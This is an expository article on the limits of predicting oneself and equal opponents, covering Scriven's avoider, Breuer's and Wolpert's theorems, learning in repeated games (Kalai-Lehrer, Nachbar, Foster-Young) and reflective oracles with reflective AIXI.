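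To check a machine with 10 bits of memory, an observer needs to watch it for 1,024 steps. For a machine with 100 bits, the wait can be about 10^30 steps, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. The observer must also store the machine's n bits and a counter that can reach 2^n, which needs about n more bits. It can therefore use this method to check machines up to about half its own size, but not a copy of itself.

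Hibbard argues that a theory of a finite world can be consistent, complete and decidable, and that inaccurate models, limited memory and limited speed are more serious problems for real agents. This removes the obstacle that kept AIXI out of its own hypothesis class. But an agent may still not be able to answer a decidable question before its copy acts, and some contradictions between predictors arise even when everything is finite.

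### Scriven's avoider and the race to finish

Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that a person can always defeat a predictor, however much the predictor knows. His argument grew out of forecasts that become false when people hear them. For example, an insurance agent who turns down a careless driver reveals that he expects another accident, and the driver may take more care as a result. Keeping the forecast secret prevents this unless the driver can work it out for himself.

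Scriven considers a predictor and an avoider, which must choose one of several actions. He assumes that the avoider cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which action it takes, has all the predictor's information, and can work out what that information implies before choosing. If the information implied that the avoider would choose action A, the avoider would work this out and choose something else. So the information implies either a false prediction or none. Reversing the forecast at the last moment doesn't help the predictor, because the avoider can work out the reversed forecast too.

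Scriven's argument assumes an avoider who wants to be unpredictable. He accepts that a third person who watches both the predictor and the avoider may predict the avoider's choice, provided the avoider isn't trying to defeat that person too. He also grants that much behaviour, such as that of a rational, benevolent man, stays predictable when people know the forecast.

*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson, 1966) pointed out that Scriven took for granted that both the predictor and the avoider could finish their calculations. The predictor's failure matters only if it has enough time to finish its prediction, and the avoider needs enough time to reproduce that prediction. How long each needs depends on how much the other calculates.

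Suppose a predictor and an avoider each work by running the other's calculation, which takes as many steps as the other has available, plus 10 for bookkeeping. If the predictor has p steps and the avoider has a, the predictor finishes when p ≥ a + 10, and the avoider finishes when a ≥ p + 10. Both conditions together would require p ≥ p + 20, which is impossible, so they cannot both finish.

| Predictor has | Predictor needs | Avoider has | Avoider needs | Result |
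|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 510 | 500 | 1,010 | The predictor finishes and is right |
| 500 | 1,010 | 1,000 | 510 | The predictor can only guess, and the avoider defeats the guess |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,000 | 1,010 | Neither finishes, and both guess |

In the first row, the avoider runs out of time and makes a default choice, which the predictor finds by running all 500 steps.

Scriven's argument still fails if both sides can take shortcuts. Suppose each side could work out the other's result in half the steps the other used, plus 10. With 100 steps each, both would need 60, so both would finish. The predictor would then have correctly deduced the avoider's choice, but the avoider would have chosen something else, which is a contradiction. The two sides therefore cannot both have reliable shortcuts of this kind. Lewis and Richardson likewise rejected Scriven's assumption because of the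 surprising conclusion it led to.

Lewis and Richardson suspected that ordinary language had hidden the assumption that a predictor and an avoider can both have enough time to finish. For any avoider, some predictor has enough time, and for any predictor, some avoider has enough time. Both statements can be true even if no pair exists in which both finish. Scriven compares his result with Gödel's theorem, in which every system of a certain kind has some unprovable formula but no one formula is unprovable in all of them. That comparison supports only the claim that every predictor has some avoider it can't predict, which Lewis and Richardson accept. They reject the stronger claim that there could be a single avoider that no predictor could predict.

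Scriven could instead suppose that the avoider may delay choosing for as long as the calculation takes. No predictor with a finite time limit could then succeed. But if the avoider may have unlimited time, so may the predictor, and then neither ever stops. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Two copies with the same deadline are in the table's third row, where neither can finish running the other. This happens because their deadlines are equal, not because they are copies. For example, a program could take a time limit as input, run its opponent for as long as it can, and make a default choice if it runs out of time. An instance with 1,000 steps can predict an instance with 500. If the limits are equal, neither instance can finish running the other even on faster hardware, because both get more steps and neither gains an advantage.

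### Contradictions that speed does not remove

In 1950, Karl Popper asked whether a calculating machine could answer every question about its own future. He assumed that the machine obeyed classical physics, to show that prediction has limits even without quantum randomness. Izolda Takács traces the paradox of predictability to Popper's papers and reports that he used Gödel's work to derive the impossibility of self-prediction.

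Suppose someone asks a machine whether its next answer will be "no", and it has to reply "yes" or "no". Either reply would be false. More time or memory would not help, but a second machine watching the first could correctly answer the same question about it. Popper argued that a machine also cannot keep a complete, current description of itself, because writing the description changes the machine. He compared such a machine to Tristram Shandy, the hero of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes longer to write down his life than to live it.

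No calculator can predict everything about its own future, but many particular predictions are easy. A machine that will switch itself off at step 1,000 can correctly predict at step 10 that it will be off at step 2,000. But if it tries to learn its state at step 1,000 by simulating itself step by step, the answer will come too late. A London Review of Books review of *The Open Universe*, Popper's later book on the subject, endorsed his argument that no calculator can predict its own future. This is true if it means the calculator's whole future.

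Thomas Breuer proved in 1995 that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. Suppose a tiny world consists of an observer with two bits of memory and a lamp that is on or off. The world has eight states, but the observer has only four. When the observer's memory is 01, the lamp may be on or off. To record which, the observer would have to change its memory, which is part of the state it is trying to record.

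The proof assumes that the observer's own state is the same in at least two states of the whole system, and that whatever the observer infers about the system must agree with the observer's own state. It does not depend on computation or particular physical laws, and Breuer showed that it applies to classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or by chance. But the limit applies only to an inside observer's exact knowledge of the present state. An outside observer can measure the whole system, and the inside observer may later learn what state the system was in.

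For the same reason, an agent inside a larger world cannot exactly record every state that world could be in. The technique that lets a program contain its own text does not work for arbitrary data. A copy is outside the observer, so Breuer's theorem does not rule out recording the copy's complete state. But if the copy's memory is full of arbitrary data, an exact record fills the observer's memory, leaving no room for the observer's own data. This problem does not arise when the two are in identical states, because each already holds the other's data.

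In 2008 David Wolpert studied devices that can be set up to answer yes-or-no questions. One device can infer another if, for each question about the other's answer, it has a setup that always gives the right reply. Wolpert proved that at most one of two devices can infer the other if any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other.

The proof sets up device A to report whether B will answer "yes", and device B to report whether A will answer "no". If A is correct, it gives the same answer as B. But a "yes" from B means that A will answer "no", and a "no" from B means that A will answer "yes", so B is wrong either way. The two devices therefore cannot both be correct.

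Wolpert's proof assumes nothing about memory, speed, computability or physical laws, so it applies to ideal reasoners as well as finite ones. It shows that two copies cannot both be right about each other in every situation. One device can still infer the other without being inferred in return. Two devices can also both be right in many situations. For example, if each reports whether the other will answer "yes", both are right when they give the same answer. The theorem does not limit how often two fallible predictors can be right about each other.

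### Predicting without running the copy

Lewis and Richardson's argument does not rule out useful forecasts of a copy, because an agent may be able to make them without reproducing the copy's whole calculation. Hibbard's self-modelling agent, for example, predicts how well it would do with more computing power by looking at how its past actions turned out. It lacks the resources to run the larger version of itself, and its environment would keep changing while it tried.

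After each action, the agent adds up the rewards that followed, giving less weight to later ones, and scales the sum to estimate the total over an endless future. Suppose each round counts half as much as the one before and three rounds bring a reward of 0.4 each. The sum is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, which the agent scales up to 0.8, the total if rewards of 0.4 continued forever. It treats these estimates as observations and looks for a short program that explains them along with everything else it has seen. It uses this program to estimate the value of each possible next action, including any that would give it more memory or speed.

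Hibbard uses a chess program as an example. Diogo Ferreira had found an approximate relation between how many moves ahead such a program searches and its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. The relation can predict how well an improved program will play before anyone builds it, but not which moves it will make. Hibbard proposed a design for the self-modelling agent but did not test it. The agent's model could also be wrong, because the agent has only a limited history to learn from and limited resources to find the best program.

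Timing can also help a predictor. In AIXI's usual setting, the agent and the world each pause while the other computes. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers make both run at once in *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*. They represent the agent and the world as Moore machines, which have a fixed number of internal states and produce one output per tick of a shared clock. An agent that needs many ticks to think repeats its last output or sends a provisional one in the meantime. The world has to keep to the same clock, so it cannot take longer and longer to produce its next symbol.

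Zimmermann and colleagues cite earlier work outlining how a computable method could achieve universal induction when agent and world share a clock. This doesn't contradict the diagonal argument, because the guarantee covers only worlds that produce each symbol on schedule. A contrarian that has to finish running the predictor before it can output each symbol may be too slow. But two copies on a shared clock are equally fast, so the method doesn't let either of them run the other in advance. Each can still look for regularities in the outputs it has already seen.

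Researchers can use the same framework to measure how much performance an agent loses with a smaller model. In a preliminary simulation, Zimmermann and colleagues tested random agents in 500 random worlds with five states each. For each number of agent states from two to eight, they drew 100,000 agents and measured how far each fell short of the best score in each world. They then picked the agent whose largest shortfall was smallest. More states reduced this shortfall, but each extra state eventually helped less. The agents were not predicting copies of themselves, so the result bears on copies only indirectly, but it suggests that a limited agent may lose performance gradually rather than fail completely.

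A theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but the model only has to distinguish situations that call for different actions. A simple thermostat keeps a room warm by checking whether the temperature is above or below a set point, without tracking individual molecules. Xia makes a similar point in *The Problem with AIXI*, using the example of a brain that thinks about a galaxy without having the galaxy's complexity. Another commenter on *Embedded World-Models* drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the theorem, that an agent acts suboptimally unless its model matches the world exactly, but the theorem does not require an exact match.

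How much computation a coarse model saves depends on what it leaves out. Suppose a chess program examines every line of play six moves deep, counting each player's move separately, and each position offers 30 legal moves. The program examines 729 million lines, while a model of it that looks only two moves ahead examines 900. If the opponent has just left a queen undefended, both will probably choose to capture it, and the model gives the right answer with less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation. But if the full search shows that the capture loses the game four moves later, the model will predict the wrong move. A copy that uses the two-move model should therefore be right about obvious moves and wrong about many that require the deeper search.

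## Theorems on players who must learn to predict each other

A player that can't simulate its opponent can still learn from the opponent's past moves. But an opponent that is also learning is harder to predict than a fixed program, because its next move depends on what it believes about the player. Game theorists studied this problem in the 1990s, before Hutter defined AIXI, and their main results hold whether or not the players are computable.

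These theorems usually concern a repeated game, in which two players play the same simple game for infinitely many rounds and each sees every past move. A strategy gives the probabilities of a player's next move for every possible history of past moves. Each player wants the highest total payoff, with later rounds counting for less. Since neither knows the other's strategy, each starts with a probability for every strategy it considers possible and updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule. It then plays a best response, the strategy with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs.

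Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing its own strategy alone. In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each throw with probability 1/3. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, neither player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its strategy alone.

### When learning succeeds

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players who each know their own payoffs, play a best response to their beliefs, and give their opponent's real strategy some positive probability. This last condition is called a grain of truth. The paper proves that, with probability one, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium and stays close. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the other is rational.

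In the proof, the grain of truth makes each player's forecasts of future play converge to the true probabilities, as in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Each player is then choosing a best response to a nearly correct forecast, which is almost the definition of an equilibrium.

"Close" means that, for any ε, there is a round after which some ε-Nash equilibrium gives the possible continuations of the game nearly the same probabilities as the players' real strategies do, ignoring very unlikely continuations. This covers only what the players will actually do, not how they would have answered moves that nobody made.

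### A class that contains its own best responses

The theorem assumes a grain of truth, but it is difficult to find a set of strategies that provides one. The set must contain the best responses of players who believe their opponent's strategy comes from that set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Each round counts 90% as much as the one before, so earning 3 in every round is worth 30 in total, and earning 1 in every round is worth 10.

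The set consists of "grim trigger" strategies, one for each round, plus g_∞, which never defects first. For example, g₁₀ cooperates until round 10 and defects from then on, but if the opponent defects earlier, g₁₀ defects for ever from the next round.

If A believes that B uses a grim trigger, A's best response is also a grim trigger. Once either player has defected, B will defect forever, and A can do no better than defect too. Until then, A has seen only cooperation, so A's only decision is when to stop cooperating.

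For example, suppose A is 95% sure that B is g₁₀ and gives the other 5% to g_∞. If A defects in round 9, it collects 4 then and 1 in every later round, for a total value of 13. Any plan that cooperates in round 9 is worth less than 12.2, because B will probably defect in round 10. Defecting before round 9 would give up rounds of safe cooperation, so A plays g₉.

Suppose B is g_∞, and gave a small probability to each of the other grim triggers, including g₉. A defects in round 9, and both players defect from round 10 on, earning 1 per round when they could have earned 3. They are now in equilibrium and predict each other perfectly. But A still wrongly believes, with 95% confidence, that B was about to defect. No later move can correct this, since g₁₀ and g_∞ now behave identically.

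### How tit-for-tat breaks the property

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Leike and colleagues point out that the set no longer contains its own best responses once it includes tit-for-tat.

Suppose A assigns an 80% probability to B playing g₁₀ and 20% to B playing tit-for-tat. If A keeps cooperating, the two strategies behave identically until round 10, when g₁₀ defects and tit-for-tat doesn't. A's best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in round 10. If B also defects in round 10, it is playing g₁₀, and A should defect forever. If B cooperates, it is playing tit-for-tat, and A should return to cooperating. A then gets nothing in round 11, because B copies the defection, but earns 3 in every round after that.

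Counted from round 10, this plan is worth 10 against g₁₀ and 28.3 against tit-for-tat, a weighted average of 13.66. No strategy in the set is worth more than 13.2 from there, so A's plan must be outside the set. It differs from the strategies in the set because a grim trigger never returns to cooperation and tit-for-tat never defects first. If B considers only strategies in the set, it assigns probability zero to A's actual strategy.

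Adding A's plan to the set may not be enough, because players would then have another strategy to respond to, and their best responses might again fall outside the set. The set of all strategies contains every best response. But Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member a positive probability. At the other extreme, each player could consider only the other's strategy in some chosen equilibrium, but then neither would have anything to learn. The first rich set between these extremes came more than twenty years after Kalai and Lehrer's theorem and applies to players who share a reflective oracle.

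### Nachbar's theorem

Some of the difficulty is unavoidable. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that optimising conflicts with learning to predict, and Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised the result. For a large class of repeated games, no beliefs meet all of these conditions:

- Learnability: if each player uses a strategy that the other considers possible, their forecasts of the next move become accurate, except in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.
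- Caution and symmetry: the players consider a wide range of strategies possible, and the range is the same for both, though they may assign different probabilities within it.
- Purity: the range includes deterministic strategies and not only randomised ones.
- Consistency: each player has a best response that the other considers possible.

The game of matching pennies shows the conflict. A and B each turn a penny to heads or tails. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose each player is certain that the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and considers every bias equally likely. After k heads in n rounds, each player should then forecast heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. These beliefs are learnable, because the forecasts would converge on the bias of a real coin. Both players hold the same beliefs, which exclude no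 bias and so include the deterministic strategies "always heads" and "always tails".

But neither player randomizes. A plays heads whenever its forecast for heads is above 1/2 and tails whenever it is below 1/2, and B does the reverse. In the table, each player chooses heads if its forecast is exactly 1/2.

| Round | A's forecast that B plays heads | A plays | B's forecast that A plays heads | B plays |
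|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Heads | 1/2 | Heads |
| 2 | 2/3 | Heads | 2/3 | Tails |
| 3 | 1/2 | Heads | 3/4 | Tails |
| 4 | 2/5 | Tails | 4/5 | Tails |
| 5 | 1/3 | Tails | 2/3 | Tails |
| 6 | 2/7 | Tails | 4/7 | Tails |
| 7 | 1/4 | Tails | 1/2 | Heads |
| 8 | 1/3 | Tails | 4/9 | Heads |

Every move in the table is certain, but no forecast gives any move a probability above 4/5. Consistency fails because neither player's best response amounts to flipping a coin with a fixed bias. Nachbar's 2003 working paper compares this to each player being sure that they are more sophisticated than the other.

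The general proof uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin":

1. Take any strategy σ that B thinks A might use.
2. Some strategy for B is σ's evil twin. If A learned to forecast the twin, A would see that continuing with σ was a mistake. When σ is a deterministic strategy in matching pennies, the twin can work out σ's next move and play whatever beats it.
3. Caution, symmetry and purity together ensure that A considers the twin possible. Roughly, if B thinks A can carry out σ, then A thinks B can carry out something just as complex, and the twin is hardly more complex than σ.
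4. By learnability, A would learn to forecast the twin if B were using it. A plan to continue with σ regardless is therefore not a best response for A.
5. This is true of every σ that B considers possible, so B considers none of A's best responses possible.

The twin resembles a contrarian, but the conditions conflict even if no player is one, as long as A considers a contrarian opponent possible. In the 1997 paper's computational version, the conditions also conflict if each player cares little about future rounds and considers possible exactly the strategies that a Turing machine with access to coin tosses can carry out. The later work showed that the general result still holds when players randomise and also settle for nearly optimal strategies.

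Two copies of the same program start with the same beliefs, so they may well satisfy symmetry automatically. The theorem shows that players can't rely on broad, cautious beliefs to guarantee that they will predict each other, but it doesn't show that two particular players will fail to do so. As Nachbar puts it, beliefs that are both learnable and consistent must already have some equilibrium assumption built into them.

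### Foster and Young's theorem

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, made no assumption about the players' beliefs or how they learn from past moves. They changed the prizes in matching pennies. If both players choose heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both choose tails, a milk shake. If A chooses heads and B tails, A buys B a Coke, and if A chooses tails and B heads, a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

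When players care only about the current round, A plays tails if it is sure enough that B will play tails. If B forecasts this correctly, B plays heads, and A's forecast is wrong. No pair of definite moves lets both players forecast well, so at least one of them has to randomise.

A perfectly rational player randomises only if both moves have exactly the same expected value. Suppose B values buying the cone at −1.02, the chips at 0.97, the coke at 1.01 and the shake at −0.99. B's two moves then have the same expected value only if B thinks the probability that A will play heads is exactly 196/399, or about 0.491. If B puts it at 0.492, B should play tails for certain, and if B puts it at 0.490, B should play heads for certain.

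B's forecast can depend only on B's initial beliefs and the moves so far. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, so B can have at most about a million different forecasts. B's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, independently of A's, so the probability that they exactly match one of those forecasts is zero. This holds in every round, so at least one player is always forecasting badly. Foster and Young credit James Jordan with the first argument of this kind, for players who ignore the future.

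Foster and Young extended the result to players who plan ahead. Each player's payoff is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with a small random amount added to each payoff once before play begins. One player's gain is nearly the other's loss, and either can secure an expected payoff of almost zero by tossing a fair coin. If both forecast well, neither can expect to earn much more than zero. But if A were almost certain to play one move, B would foresee it and win nearly 1 in that round. Good forecasts therefore require both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, which they will do only if they are exactly indifferent between their moves each time. They prove that such repeated indifference also has probability zero.

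A player counts as having learned to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts goes to zero, so occasional bad forecasts are allowed. The theorem covers any finite two-player zero-sum game whose equilibria all use every available move, after small random changes to its payoffs. For almost all of the resulting payoffs, at least one player fails this test with probability one, and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium. For other finite games with normally distributed changes, failure has a positive probability but isn't certain.

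Unlike Scriven's avoider, Foster and Young's players only want their prizes, but their incentives still lead them to defeat each other's forecasts. Their behaviour may look quite regular to an outside observer. In matching pennies, players who forecast from past frequencies, like those in the table, each end up choosing heads about half the time, which is the equilibrium frequency. They can predict this average but fail to predict each other's next move.

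Correct beliefs about the whole population of possible opponents don't solve this problem either. Such beliefs can approach an equilibrium, but Foster and Young show that they still give poor forecasts of almost every individual opponent.

The theorem assumes that the players' tastes are independent, but an exact copy has the same tastes as the original. A player that knows it is facing a copy also knows the copy's payoffs. Foster and Young see no conflict between rationality and prediction when both players know the payoffs and the game has a single equilibrium. In ordinary matching pennies for a dollar, each player can toss a fair coin and correctly expect the other to do the same. The theorem therefore applies better to equally capable strangers than to copies that recognise each other.

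### Which assumptions a positive result could drop

Players who can learn to predict each other must violate at least one assumption of each theorem that would otherwise apply. Several are open to change:

- *Perfect optimisation.* Foster and Young's argument fails if players may randomise between moves of nearly equal value. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* describes players who do almost as well as possible given their current hypothesis about the opponent, and replace the hypothesis when it fails a test. This change alone does not avoid Nachbar's theorem.
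- *The ability to learn every strategy considered possible.* Norman (2022) argues that players need only be able to learn optimal play. With this weaker requirement, learning is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, where both players gain by making matching choices.
- *Broad and symmetric beliefs.* The players could rule out most strategies from the start, as the grim-trigger players do, or one could consider more complex strategies than the other. The first option requires them to have suitable beliefs before they meet, and the second means that they are no longer equals.
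- *Correct forecasts of real strategies.* *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that when players lack information about each other, the right test is whether their beliefs are in equilibrium. This asks for less than accurate prediction of a particular opponent.
- *A complete probability distribution over the opponent's behaviour.* The forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* suggests infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning with partial models, as a possible solution. Its agents can describe some features of an opponent without assigning a probability to everything it might do.
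- *Learning only from moves.* Foster and Young's players see nothing of each other except their actions. Players who could read each other's code, or consult a shared device that answers questions about both of them, would have information that the theorem excludes.

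## Reflective oracles: a proof that equals can model each other

In 1987 the economist Ken Binmore imagined a game between Turing machines that exchange their full descriptions before they play. He concluded that such a machine could predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game. A shared oracle that answers questions about all the players removes this restriction. An oracle is a device that a machine can consult in a single step, and its inner workings are left unspecified. The best-known kind, a halting oracle, reports whether a given program ever stops. It would not help Binmore's players, because it covers only ordinary programs, and a player that consults it is not an ordinary program.

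*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that can answer questions even about the machines that consult it. A player with access to this oracle can treat its opponents as ordinary parts of its world, whereas game theory usually needs a separate list of all the players.

### The oracle's rules

The machines in this theory can compute, toss coins and call the oracle O. A query names a machine M and a fraction p, and asks whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. Suppose for now that M always stops and returns either 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every query:

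- If M returns 1 with a probability above p, O answers 1 for certain.
- If M returns 1 with a probability below p, O answers 0 for certain.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer either way, at random.

M may itself call O, so the rules require O's answers to be consistent with the behaviour those answers cause. Calls to O are independent, even when they repeat the same query, like tosses of the same coin.

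The third rule is essential. In slides on reflective AIXI, Fallenstein and colleagues describe a simpler oracle that correctly reports the output of any program that stops and may give any answer for the rest. It fails because a program can query the oracle about its own output and then return the opposite. This program always stops, so the oracle must report its output correctly, but any definite answer it gives will be wrong.

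### The contrarian asks about itself

Let T be a machine that queries the reflective oracle on whether T is more likely to output α than β. T outputs β if the oracle returns 1 and α if it returns 0. T can refer to itself in the query because Kleene's recursion theorem gives it access to its own code.

Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1. T then outputs α with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, T would be more likely to output α, and the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, so q would be 1. If q were above 1/2, T would be more likely to output β, and the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, so q would be 0. Only q = 1/2 is consistent. T then outputs each symbol half the time, and neither of the oracle's answers is false.

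The same reasoning works for other thresholds. If T queried whether its probability of outputting α was above 0.3 and did the opposite, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7, so that T output α with probability exactly 0.3. T also can't contradict the oracle by repeating the original query 1,001 times and doing the opposite of the majority answer. If each answer is 1 half the time, so is the majority answer, and T still outputs each symbol half the time.

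If a machine follows the oracle's answer instead of inverting it, outputting α whenever the answer is 1, then q = 0, q = 1/2 and q = 1 are all consistent. So there are many reflective oracles, and they give different answers about machines like this one.

### Why a consistent oracle exists

For T alone, a graph is enough to show that a consistent answer exists. As q rises from 0 to 1, T's probability of outputting α falls continuously from 1 to 0, so it must equal 1/2 somewhere. At that point the oracle may randomise with any probability, including that value of q. If the oracle could only return 0 or 1, its answer would jump from one to the other and miss the crossing point.

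The general proof has to do this for all machines at once. It uses two infinite tables, one listing the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the other listing the probability that each machine returns 1. Given any two such tables, one can revise them as follows:

1. For each query (M, p), look up M's entry. If it is above p, set the oracle's probability to 1. If it is below p, set it to 0. If it equals p, choose any probability.
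2. For each machine, look one step ahead. If it stops now, its entry is 1 or 0, according to its output. If it takes an ordinary step, copy the entry for the state that follows. If it tosses a coin or calls the oracle, average the entries for the two possible next states, using the coin's or the oracle's probabilities as weights.

A pair of tables describes a reflective oracle if this revision can leave it unchanged. Fallenstein and colleagues use Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions, to prove that such a pair exists. The theorem requires the permitted revisions of any entry to form an unbroken range, and they do because any probability is allowed in a tie. The theorem does not provide a way to find such a pair.

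When a finite set of queries refers only to itself and each machine makes a limited number of calls, finding the oracle's answers amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues build the corresponding game, which has three players for the contrarian. The first player decides the oracle's answer. Choosing 0 gives a sure payoff of 1/2, while choosing 1 gives a payoff of 1 if the second player chooses 0 and nothing otherwise. The third player's payoffs force the second to choose 1 exactly as often as the first does. If the first player chooses 1 with probability q, the expected payoff from choosing 1 is therefore 1 − q, so the only equilibrium is again q = 1/2.

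### Two players in a single round

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, without working out how good either of them is. Let u₀ and u₁ be the utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, of the outcomes of actions 0 and 1. The agent describes a machine E that returns 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2, which is true exactly when action 1 is better. If action 0 brings $20, action 1 brings $15 and utility is the number of dollars divided by 20, E returns 1 with probability 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20.

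If the world contains an opponent, E has to run the opponent's program to compute the outcome. An opponent of the same type consists of a single oracle call, so its program finishes at once and there is no infinite regress. The two players' machines refer to each other's source code, which the recursion theorem permits.

Suppose A and B play matching pennies, where A wins 1 if the coins match and B wins 1 if they differ. Let a and b be their probabilities of playing heads. A's machine E returns 1 with probability b, and B's returns 1 with probability 1 − a. If b were above 1/2, A would always play heads, so B would always play tails and b would be 0. If b were below 1/2, A would always play tails, so B would always play heads and b would be 1. Hence b = 1/2, and the same argument gives a = 1/2. All the randomness in their play comes from the oracle's answers.

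Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any game with finitely many players and actions, the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if the oracle is reflective, and every Nash equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle. For example, suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and both gain if their choices match. With one reflective oracle both play heads, with another both play tails, and with a third both choose at random. The players' programs are identical in all three cases, so the oracle determines which equilibrium they play.

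In matching pennies, each player models the other correctly, in that it assigns the right probabilities to the other's moves, but it still can't tell which move the other will make next. Correct models also don't lead these agents to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent compares its own actions while holding the opponent's fixed. Defecting then looks better whatever the opponent does, so two copies that predict each other perfectly both defect.

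### Filling in for machines that never stop

A universal predictor must also consider machines that may run for ever. For such a machine M, the oracle must answer 1 if M returns 1 with probability above p, and 0 if M returns 0 with probability above 1 − p. Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and never stops with probability 0.2. The oracle must then answer 1 for every p below 0.3 and 0 for every p above 0.5, but it can answer either way for p from 0.3 to 0.5.

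In the original definition, the answers switch from 1 to 0 at a single cutoff somewhere in this free range. Leike and colleagues let the oracle randomise anywhere in the range, but Wyeth and colleagues went back to a single cutoff, which is easier to extend to machines with more than two possible outputs. If M's cutoff is 0.4, a program can locate it by repeatedly halving the interval:

| Query p | Answer | The cutoff lies between |
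|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 and 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 and 1/2 |
| 3/8 | 1 | 3/8 and 1/2 |
| 7/16 | 0 | 3/8 and 7/16 |

After ten queries the interval is less than 0.001 wide. The program then treats M as a machine that returns 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. The oracle has in effect divided the missing 0.2 equally between the two outputs. The search never runs M, so it finishes even if M wouldn't halt.

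A reflective oracle repairs the leak in Levin's version of Solomonoff induction. Every machine then corresponds to a distribution without a leak, and any machine with the oracle can estimate that distribution's probabilities to any accuracy.

### Reflective Solomonoff induction and reflective AIXI

The 2015 slides describe a predictor built on this. It draws a machine at random, favouring shorter ones, and uses the oracle to work out the probability that the machine would produce the data seen so far. It keeps the machine with that probability and otherwise draws again. When it keeps one, it outputs that machine's next bit. The predictor is itself a machine with access to the oracle, so it is one of its own hypotheses.

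Fallenstein and colleagues state a theorem that the predictor converges to perfect predictions in any world that a machine with the same oracle can generate. One such world always outputs the bit that the predictor considers less likely. The predictor learns to give each bit a probability of 1/2, and the world's bits become as random as coin tosses. The predictor still loses one bit per symbol, as a computable predictor might against its own contrarian, but here no other predictor with the same information could do better.

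Unlike a computable mixture, this one can give its own contrarian a positive share, so it keeps its grain of truth. The contrarian now behaves randomly too, so each new bit halves both its probability for the bits so far and the mixture's, and the ratio between the two can stay constant for ever.

Reflective AIXI replaces AIXI's hypotheses in the same way, so the new hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. According to the slides, an agent that learns it is in such a world plays, roughly speaking, a Nash equilibrium. Leike and colleagues note that the 2015 paper stated without proof that a machine with the oracle could compute the optimal actions, and they supplied a proof the following year.

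### A mixture that belongs to its own class

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem on repeated games requires a set of strategies that is wide enough to learn from and that contains its own best responses. We can build such a set by listing all machines that can call the oracle as T₁, T₂, T₃, … Each machine takes the history of the game as input and outputs a move. The oracle completes the probabilities of any machine that may fail to stop, so every machine yields a strategy. The set contains every computable strategy, including tit-for-tat, which spoiled the set of grim triggers.

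A player who doesn't know the opponent's strategy needs a mixture ζ over this class. For every strategy π in the class, there should be a constant c > 0 such that ζ(h) ≥ c · π(h) for every history h. The player's best response has to stay within the class, so a machine with the oracle must be able to compute ζ. A weighted sum of the strategies works if the weights total 1 and a program can estimate them accurately. But Solomonoff-style weights total less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below, so predicting the next move has the same problem with ratios as it does with Solomonoff's mixture.

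Wyeth and colleagues avoid the problem with a machine Q that refers to itself:

1. Q obtains its own text, using Kleene's recursion theorem.
2. By halving intervals as above, Q asks the oracle what probability D the completed version of Q gives to the moves so far.
3. For each possible next move, Q adds up w · π(history) · π(move) / D over more and more strategies π, so the total only rises.
4. Q outputs a move at random with these probabilities, and runs for ever with whatever probability is left over.

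The oracle completes Q to give the strategy ζ. Step 2 isn't circular, because D concerns only earlier moves and Q never runs itself.

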